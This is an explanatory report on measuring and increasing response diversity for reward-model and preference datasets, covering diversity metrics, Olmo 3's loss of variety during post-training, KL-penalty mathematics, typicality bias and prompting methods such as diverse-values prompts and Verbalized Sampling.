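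Coverage depends on the size of the set. If the policy writes a religious condolence once in 100 samples, 4 per cent of four-response sets will contain one, compared with 15 per cent of 16-response sets. The weakness of coverage is that someone has to think of the kinds of response in advance. A language model usually has to count them, and a person should check a sample of its classifications.

Variation in quality must be measured separately from variation in content, because two responses can differ greatly in content and be equally good. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. It must be calculated within each prompt, because only differences between responses to the same prompt can produce a quality gap in a preference pair. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, Karouzos and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.4 for the base model and 1.5 for the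 final non-reasoning model, on scores out of 10. However, they do not separate differences between prompts from differences between responses to the same prompt.

Some of the spread in scores is also noise from the judge. The developer can measure this noise by scoring each response several times, then subtract its variance from the variance of scores within the set. If little remains, the judge has no consistent basis for ranking the responses.

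### How length, off-topic text and errors inflate the scores

Many diversity measures give short texts higher scores. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write five-sentence stories, then chose pairs using the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization*, which selects preferred responses that are both good and diverse. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. The reward model that scored quality also gave shorter stories higher scores. When the researchers required the two stories in a pair to differ in length by no more than five words, the average difference fell to about one word. They used the pairs for DPO, but a reward model trained on the unmatched pairs could just as easily learn to score shorter answers higher.

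Karouzos and colleagues found that response length did not explain their results. Answers to grade-school maths problems and to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both averaged about 140 words, but their mean embedding distances were 0.13 and 0.26 respectively. This comparison is between tasks, so length could still matter among responses to the same prompt.

Off-topic text and errors also raise the scores. In the four-response example, the Vendi score would be 1.75 whether the one unrelated response was a good alternative answer or off-topic text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures of wording were especially unreliable on low-quality sets, where their accuracy fell below 40 per cent, while measures of meaning remained accurate.

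One remedy is to remove unacceptable responses before measuring diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all responses and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, the loss of diversity after post-training was 83 per cent as large among correct responses as among all responses. On HumanEval, a programming test, it was less than 10 per cent as large, so most of the base model's apparent variety had come from programs that failed.

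Filtering out low-quality responses can reverse which model appears more diverse. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-tuned models often looked less diverse than base models on ordinary measures, but were more diverse when only outputs above a quality threshold were counted. One likely reason is that tuned models produce more acceptable outputs from the same number of samples. Developers should therefore report both how many responses passed the filter and how varied those responses were.

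A reward model has to give low scores to many kinds of bad response, including rare ones that training could make common. Developers should therefore measure the diversity of the rejected responses separately and count the kinds of failure they contain. The drop in distance after filtering can't replace this measurement, because it combines differences among the bad responses with differences between good and bad ones.

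### NoveltyBench and useful variety

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines variety by its value to a user. Two responses count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names does not count. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as equivalent or different and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts ten responses to each prompt into groups of equivalent responses, and the number of groups is the score.

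Of the 20 models tested in early 2025, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different responses in ten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B 6.7. A second score, utility, multiplies the quality of each new response by a weight that decreases down the list, and scores repeats as zero. Llama 3.2 1B's utility was 2.8 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.3, so many of its different responses were poor. Utility suits a user who reads responses in order, but the responses in a reward-model dataset have no order. For such a dataset, the number of different responses is more useful, counted separately for good and bad responses.

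The classifier's errors make small differences in score less reliable. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues report its accuracy on 100 held-out pairs as 79 per cent in the main text and 71 per cent in an appendix. If it wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, and its errors were independent, ten interchangeable responses would score about 2.0 instead of 1. The real effect must be smaller, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8, but scores near 2 may still contain a good deal of classifier error.

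### How well do automatic measures agree with people?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that n-gram measures were poor at detecting differences in content. Neural similarity models did better, and people did best. Later embedding models have narrowed the gap on some tasks. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), embedding diversity had an overall rank correlation of 0.80 with human judgments, compared with 0.64 for vocabulary diversity and 0.59 for NoveltyBench's classifier. Within individual task categories, the correlation for embedding diversity ranged from 0.43 to 0.82.

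*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared a language-model judge with embedding and n-gram measures of diversity and found that they ranked generation methods similarly but agreed less about individual outputs. The n-gram measures were close to their maximum once the judge's diversity score reached 2 or 3 out of 5, so they could not distinguish moderately varied sets from highly varied ones.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) includes a small check that fits the same pattern. People and a language-model judge compared the diversity of two models' responses to 18 prompts. The average preference for the first model was 0.66 for people and 0.67 for the judge. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 prompts it lists is only about 0.41.

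Human ratings also have problems. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated one training method's stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality. Their diversity score, relative to other methods' scores, was also lower from human raters than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that raters may be reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) notes an earlier finding that people struggle to judge sets of more than ten sentences. Asking people whether two responses differ in a useful way is therefore probably more reliable than asking them to rate a set of 16 long ones.

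### A measuring procedure

A reasonable sample is about 500 prompts from the planned dataset, in the same mix of tasks, with 16 responses to each. Karouzos and colleagues used roughly these numbers. A coverage of 15 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 500 prompts, compared with 3.6 with 100.

The responses being measured should come from the model, system prompt, length limit and sampling settings planned for the real dataset, and these should be recorded. When Karouzos and colleagues changed the base model's settings from temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7 to temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 (top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens), embedding distance fell by 11 per cent and EAD by 18 per cent. Any reasoning that the judge will not see should be removed. Plain independent sampling under the same settings should serve as a baseline for the method being tested.

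If the real candidate sets will have four responses, coverage should be estimated for sets of four. When c of the 16 independent samples for a prompt are of the named kind, the chance that a random four include at least one is 1 − C(16 − c, 4)/C(16, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if one of the 16 is a religious condolence, the chance is 25 per cent. The coverage estimate is the average of this chance over all the prompts, including those where no sample is of the named kind.

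For each type of task, report the following:

- mean embedding distance and the Vendi score, for all responses and for acceptable ones, with the number that were acceptable;
- coverage of each named kind of response, including known kinds of failure;
- the spread of judge scores within each prompt, after subtracting the judge's own noise;
- the contradiction score, where factual claims or positions matter;
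- response length, with EAD only as a check on wording.

The next step is to read the responses to 20 or 30 prompts, some with high scores and some with low ones. The averages are useful for choosing between generation methods, but a prompt's score on one automatic measure is not a good enough reason to discard it.

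## Why repeated samples from one model resemble each other

A pretrained language model gives fairly varied answers to the same prompt, but it usually loses much of that variety during post-training, when developers turn it into an assistant. Post-training normally has three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce example answers; preference tuning, often with DPO; and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each stage for Olmo 3, which shows where most of the loss occurs in one family of models. The reasons for the loss differ by stage.

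### Which stages cost Olmo 3 its variety

The Allen Institute for AI released intermediate versions of its 7-billion-parameter models, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them: the base model, three successive versions of Think (which reasons in writing before it answers), three of Instruct (which answers directly), and six RL-Zero models (trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model). Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, news summaries, stories and contested questions of value. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

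| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the final Think model scored 1.3, so 16 answers to one problem contained little more variety than a single answer. These scores measure the variety in the responses a developer would have to build pairs from, but Karouzos and colleagues did not train a reward model on those responses.

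Instruct's 38 per cent loss is relative to the base model, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent. Instruct's fine-tuning therefore raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level. DPO then removed over a third of Instruct's remaining variety, compared with about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to lose, since DPO makes only small updates when the two responses in a pair are alike. That explanation would fit on-policy pairs better than Olmo 3's pairs, many of which came from two Qwen3 models. Instruct's preference data also differed from Think's in including multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

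Reinforcement learning changed diversity little on average, but its effect varied by task. On GSM8K, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37 per cent of the base level, the largest loss from any stage after SFT. The reward there depends on a checkable answer, and the model appears to have converged on one dominant way of reaching it.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the variety partly because training had changed them so little. They also improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. On story writing, a judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

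Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning made Think's answers alike, suppressing it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, but variety barely changed on most tasks, so they concluded that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. Embedding distance did roughly double on the three summarisation tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, for example, although the paper reports no recovery on any task. The summaries also became much worse, and bad summaries may account for much of the extra variety.

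### What narrow fine-tuning data does

SFT raises the probability of the example answers. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model's answers converge on the distribution of those examples. Suppose the base model gives a religious condolence in 10 per cent of its answers, but only 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contain one. Fine-tuning will move the model's rate towards 1 per cent, even though no one labelled the religious replies as worse.

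Think's 2.3 million examples came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both are post-trained reasoning models, so their answers had probably already become less varied. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on this broader data recovered a median of 40 per cent of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed.

The recovery was 89 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but only 13 per cent on PRISM, which consists of value-laden conversations. On WildBench and IFEval, variety fell further. Adding more sources therefore does not automatically supply the missing kinds of answer.

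Karouzos and colleagues describe the link between data and variety as a correlation, which is all their evidence supports. The two datasets differ in the number of teachers, but Instruct's data also removes the reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions, and its training began from a model whose responses had already become less varied. A proper test would train the same model on two datasets that differ only in how many models wrote the answers. All 13 models are also the same size and from the same family, so other developers' models may lose their variety at other stages.

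Broader data did not produce a more varied final model either. Instruct's responses were much more varied than Think's after SFT, but slightly less varied by the end of training. Something in the later stages removed the advantage, and the mathematics of preference training may explain it.

### How a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability

The explanation starts from the KL-penalised objective. Write π(y) for the trained policy's probability of response y and π_ref(y) for that of the reference model, normally the model that training started from. With β again as the weight of the penalty, the objective is

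Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. The value of adding probability, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model, so the argument covers both methods.

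Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, A scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁴, or about 55, so the policy gives A about 98 per cent of the time, even though a difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model means that labellers prefer A in only 55 per cent of comparisons. The share of pairs drawn from these two responses that compare A with B falls from half to about 3.5 per cent.

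If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, if the reference model gives one religious condolence for every 99 secular ones and the reward model scores both kinds equally, the trained model keeps that ratio. This kind of training preserves existing imbalances between equally good answers, and it can turn small differences in score into large new imbalances.

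*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak KL penalty, or with equal rewards, both reverse and forward KL tend to define a target concentrated on few answers. Perfect optimisation would then produce a narrow policy. Many researchers had blamed the use of reverse KL, the usual direction. Reverse KL has a reputation for settling on one kind of answer, and forward KL for covering them all.

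*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula but reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is true but of little help to someone collecting pairs, because a response with a low probability is rarely sampled. In the example above, B keeps a probability of about 2 per cent, so a set of four candidates will usually not contain it.

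Papers also disagree about which part of the objective makes responses alike. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* does, and not to the KL penalty. But the competing explanations all predict that responses become more alike when β is small and when the reward model gives similar answers scores that differ by more than β.

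This explanation could account for Olmo 3's loss of variety during DPO, but not during SFT, which involves no reward. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, yet the RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety. One reason may be that a pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score. Another is that the formula describes the result of training to completion, and real training stops earlier.

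### When labellers prefer typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one acceptable answer scores higher than another because people prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process. If labellers share these tendencies, their labels will favour the most conventional of several equally good answers, and so will a reward model that learns the labels accurately.

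Zhang, Yu and colleagues represent this by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the response's real value, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives the response. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y)) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

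Among responses of equal value, the policy's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 5. Two equally good answers that the reference model gave 60 and 40 per cent of the time now appear about 88 and 12 per cent of the time, since 0.6⁵ is about 7.6 times 0.4⁵. If the original split were 99 and 1 per cent, the rarer answer would almost never appear.

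To test whether α is positive, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable response tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure probability and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

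This is good evidence that raters favour typical text among equally correct answers, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is typical. Helpfulness also depends on clarity and completeness, and conventional answers may well be clearer. We cannot put 0.57 into the exponent either, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole response, while the estimate uses the average per token. In a response of 100 tokens, a difference of 0.1 in the average is a difference of 10 in the total.

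The paper calls typicality bias a fundamental cause of collapse, but the test shows only that the bias exists in one dataset, not how much of the lost variety it explains. In Olmo 3's Think line, most of the loss came before any preference training. Typicality bias could have contributed to that earlier loss only indirectly, by making the teacher models' responses less varied.

The HelpSteer raters were people, whereas self-labelled data is judged by a language model, which may favour text that it finds probable. When the model judges its own responses, the typical answer is the one it would have given. The simplified loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* is the extreme case, because it rewards a response only for its log-probability under the model.

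Repeated rounds would compound the effect. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, and what counts as typical text for the judge changes with it, the exponents multiply. An exponent of 1.5 per round becomes about 5 after four rounds, enough to turn a 60/40 split between equally good answers into roughly 89/11. No one has measured these exponents in a real self-rewarding loop, so the calculation shows only what a modest bias could do.

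### Is the lost variety only lost errors?

A reasonable objection is that post-training is supposed to remove some variety. The base model gives many different answers to a maths problem because many of its answers are wrong. If training removes the wrong ones, the remaining answers will be more alike, and the lost variety isn't worth restoring.

Karouzos and colleagues compared all responses with only the correct ones. The table gives their embedding distances on six tasks with checkable answers, first for the base model and then for the final Instruct model. The last column divides the loss of distance among correct responses by the loss among all responses.

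| Task | Distance, all responses | Distance, correct responses | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
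| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues mostly report shares close to these, such as 83 per cent for IFEval, but they give 38 per cent for MBPP. That may be a slip, because 38 per cent is the share of the loss that disappears when only correct programs count. A separate measure supports the higher figure. When they compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, the average distance still fell from 0.93 to 0.69.

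The HumanEval result supports the objection, but it rests on little data. According to the paper's pass rates, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. So at most 23 problems could have the two correct programs that the comparison needs, and these were probably the easiest problems, for which correct programs tend to look alike anyway.

So on five of the six tasks, most of the narrowing occurred among correct answers. Stories and questions of value have no set of correct answers to filter by (a secular condolence, for example, is not a corrected version of a religious one), so the objection is harder to apply to them.

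Even where the objection holds, it only partly helps someone building reward-model data. A user is better off without the wrong answers, but a reward model learns to penalise an error from pairs in which the error loses. If a model solved every problem with probability 0.56, the base model's average on GSM8K, 49 per cent of independently sampled pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. At Think's average of 93 per cent, 13 per cent would. The true figures are lower because the models almost always solve some problems and almost never solve others.

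Narrowing can also leave a model's samples without a correct answer. On TruthfulQA, first-attempt accuracy fell only slightly between the base model and the final Think model, from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent. But the share of prompts with at least one correct answer among 16 fell from 28.5 to 19.3 per cent, so a judge comparing those answers would more often have no correct one to prefer. In both models, taking the most common of the 16 answers was less accurate than taking the first, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

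### Different models also give similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that sampling from several models instead of one may reduce repetition less than expected. They collected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times at temperature 1.0. They report results for 25 of the models in detail.

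When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, and the two models used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

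These similarities look high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of responses from the whole collection, but random pairs usually answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Among the pairs that Jiang and colleagues sampled from single models, with a setting meant to increase variety, 61 per cent exceeded 0.8.

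Based on this evidence, models repeat ideas, but embedding similarity exaggerates how much. It is especially weak evidence that different models share ideas, because the lowest average similarity scores between models are about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

Counting the ideas directly gives firmer results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The figure was 90.2 per cent in a separate set of answers from 43 open models, supplied by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster of answers about weaving, but weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of that set. The remaining answers were spread thinly over many comparisons.

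Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor rather than a list, 85 per cent used the river. Two of those answers drawn at random would both be river metaphors 72 per cent of the time, even though the pool came from 15 models and three companies.

However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, ambition and the internet. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for about half of the answers that the labelling model could classify. People might also usually choose the river, since it is an ancient metaphor, and neither study has a reliable human comparison. But even if people's answers are just as uniform, the model's lack of variety is still a problem for someone who wants varied training pairs.

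The cause of the similarity between models is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping training data, or that some models may have been trained on text generated by other models. Olmo 3 shows how the second could happen, since its fine-tuning examples came from other developers' models. Sampling from several models adds less variety when those models were trained on output from the same models.

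Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models' scores matched human judgments. They collected 31,250 judgments, with 25 people rating each response or comparing each pair. The scores matched less well for responses of similar overall quality that raters disagreed about. The study does not show that uniform training data caused this, but such data lacks comparisons between different good answers.

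## Prompting one model for different answers

A developer with only one model can still change the sampling settings and what the prompt asks for. The easiest change is to raise the temperature, which needs no new prompt and no extra model calls.

### What temperature changes

At each step, the model gives every possible token i a raw score, z_i. The software turns these scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

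p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's T = 1 probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at T = 1, they have about 81 and 19 per cent at T = 1.5, and 75 and 25 per cent at T = 2.

Typicality bias in preference labels raises the probabilities of whole responses to a power above 1. A high temperature has the opposite effect, but it doesn't fully undo the bias because it acts on one token at a time, and most tokens in a condolence affect only the wording, such as "so sorry" or "very sorry". If religious content depends on one early token with a probability of 1 per cent, setting T = 1.5 raises that probability to about 4.5 per cent. The condolences would use more varied phrases, but more than 95 in 100 would still be secular.

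Bad tokens also become more likely. If 1 per cent of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens that make no sense in the sentence, their combined share rises to about 32 per cent at T = 1.5. Real probabilities usually fall off more steeply, and top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens, but this effect still limits how far developers can raise the temperature.

The evidence for raising the temperature is mixed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled from 21 models at temperatures up to 1 and found that higher temperatures did not consistently widen the range of values. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata found more benefit from temperatures above 1 in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026). They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,833 programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four new samples per problem, the model solved 42 problems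 at the ordinary temperature and 60 at T = 1.5.

On a second task, the model planned the next 200 words or so of a book, and a plan scored well if it made the real passage easier for a language model to predict. At least one of 16 plans met the lowest quality threshold for 1,921 of 6,295 passages at the ordinary temperature and for 5,326 at T = 1.5. So raising the temperature can produce useful responses as well as new wording. However, models fine-tuned on the high-temperature plans did worse than those fine-tuned on plans from prompts that asked for different approaches.

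### How many independent samples does a rare answer take?

The other simple option is to draw more samples. If the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, then k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one sample is of that kind is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Probability per sample | Coverage with 4 samples | Coverage with 16 samples | Samples needed for 60% coverage |
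|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 92 |
| 4% | 15% | 48% | 23 |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 9 |
| 25% | 68% | 99% | 4 |

When p is 4 per cent, raising coverage from 15 to 60 per cent takes nearly six times as many samples, and most of the extra samples repeat answers the developer already has.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and p varies by prompt. Coverage of 15 per cent with four samples could mean that p is about 4 per cent on every prompt, or that p is 30 per cent on a fifth of the prompts and zero on the rest. With 23 samples, coverage would rise to about 60 per cent in the first case but only 20 per cent in the second, where no number of samples could raise it further. It is therefore worth checking how the rare answers are distributed over prompts before generating larger candidate sets.

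### Asking for diverse values in one prompt

Independent sampling is inefficient because the model writes each response without seeing the others. In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. If a quarter of the model's condolence messages are religious, 68 per cent of independently sampled sets of four will include at least one religious message. At the extreme, negatively correlated sampling would put exactly one in every set, and a quarter of all messages would still be religious.

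Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested a simple way to do this in their paper introducing the Community Alignment dataset (July 2025, revised February 2026). They first asked whether people's preferences varied more than models' answers did. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or writing help, and chose from four responses to each.

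Three of the four responses in each set expressed different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Most sets used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in a worldwide survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each of these sets had one response at each end of its dimension and a third that was balanced.

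People's choices varied widely within every country, but the 21 models, answering the same requests in English, nearly always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of these two dimensions.

The 41 per cent figure describes what people choose when the values in the answers clearly differ, so it does not mean that the other 59 per cent dislike what models normally write. The main analysis leaves out the times participants chose the ordinary Llama answer, which they did 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India. The stated reason is that the ordinary answer usually shared its values with one of the other three, so people had two options at one end of the scale and one at the other.

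The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. Sampling in several languages and translating the results might therefore add variety, but the paper does not test this.

For negatively correlated sampling, Zhang, Milli and colleagues told the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each one began. The model writes all four in one pass, so it can take the earlier ones into account. Given the request "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four independent samples with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The replies to the diverse-values prompt included an suggestion to talk through the task, a recommendation to work on it for five minutes, and a defense of slowing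 down.

Averaged over the models, the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30 to 53 per cent. If p were the same for every request, independent sampling would need 23 samples to match the first result and 9 to match the second. The prompt named none of the four values, so the gain did not depend on someone listing them in advance. However, 40 per cent of the sets still had no traditional response.

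Naming the values directly in the prompt would probably raise coverage further, but it would find only the values the developer thought to name. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this when they prepared the survey. They asked Llama for answers with different perspectives on a specified dimension, then picked the clearest by hand.

### What policies learned from the more varied sets

Zhang, Milli and colleagues next tested whether the extra coverage made preferences easier to learn. They split the opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset of value-laden conversations, into 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They compared three sources of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and sets that Llama 3.3 70B wrote with the diverse-values prompt.

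For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge then picked the response in each set that best expressed that value. The researchers used these labels in four ways: as examples in the prompt, for supervised fine-tuning, for DPO, and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They applied each method to Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The same judge compared each trained model with the original, so a win rate of 50 per cent means that training had no effect on how well the model expressed the target value.

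The table gives the DPO win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, diverse-values prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |
| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |

The paper summarises the change as a jump from close to chance to about 70 to 90 per cent across all the fine-tuning methods. Individual results vary more, from 55 to 96 per cent, with secular-rational values at the low end. One model with the diverse-values prompt beat the 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size, the exception being survival values with examples in the prompt on the smaller model.

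The first row shows that a candidate set needs contrasting responses even when the model already favours the target. The original Llama leans secular, so nearly every independent sample was secular and the judge had little to choose between. Adding traditional responses gave the judge something to reject, which made the policy more secular.

The GRPO comparison is less controlled than the DPO one because the researchers set the KL penalty separately for each run, to stop models from collapsing into refusals or one-word answers. The penalty was often 0.4 for the independent samples and 0.1 or 0.05 for the diverse sets, so policies trained on the diverse sets could move further from the reference model. The DPO runs used the same β for all three datasets, so the penalty cannot explain the differences in the table.

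These results all concern policies. The experiment trained no reward model, so it did not test whether one would resist overoptimisation. In the GRPO runs, the judge supplied the reward. The same judge also chose the training labels and scored the final models. This suits a test of whether a policy can learn the judge's preferences, but a policy that learned the judge's mistakes would score well too. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge was 86 per cent accurate for the traditional dimension and 78 per cent for the survival dimension. The win rates measure only the values in the responses, not whether the responses became less helpful in other ways.

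Even so, a reward model learns from the same kind of label, so it should benefit for the same reason the policies did.

### Verbalized Sampling

Like the diverse-values prompt, Verbalized Sampling asks the model for a list. The method comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of diversity collapse. Its prompt tells the model to write five responses, give each a numerical probability, and sample either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10.

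"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that a post-trained model gives the most typical answer to each request. On this view, a request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke, but the most typical answer to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a plausible spread of jokes, closer to what the model learned in pretraining. To check this, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities and averaged the results over ten trials. The averages were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Ordinary requests for a state kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas.

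On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of ordinary prompting, and it did better than asking for a plain list. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7 per cent. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Lowering the probability threshold in the prompt increased diversity further, so developers can adjust diversity without access to the model's internals.

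These results describe the responses, not what a reward model would learn from them. Creative writing also suits the method, because a story can be unusual without being wrong. On a factual question, asking for unlikely answers may mostly produce errors. These errors can serve as rejected responses only if the judge recognises them.

The method needs fewer calls than independent sampling. For example, it can produce 20 responses in four calls of five, although the model still has to write all 20. Zhang, Yu and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they asked for too many responses in one call. A large candidate set therefore needs several calls, and responses from different calls can repeat one another.

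If the model labels a response with a probability of 0.05, it would not necessarily write that response 5 per cent of the time, so developers should not use the label as a substitute for measuring how common the response is.

### Choosing different approaches before writing

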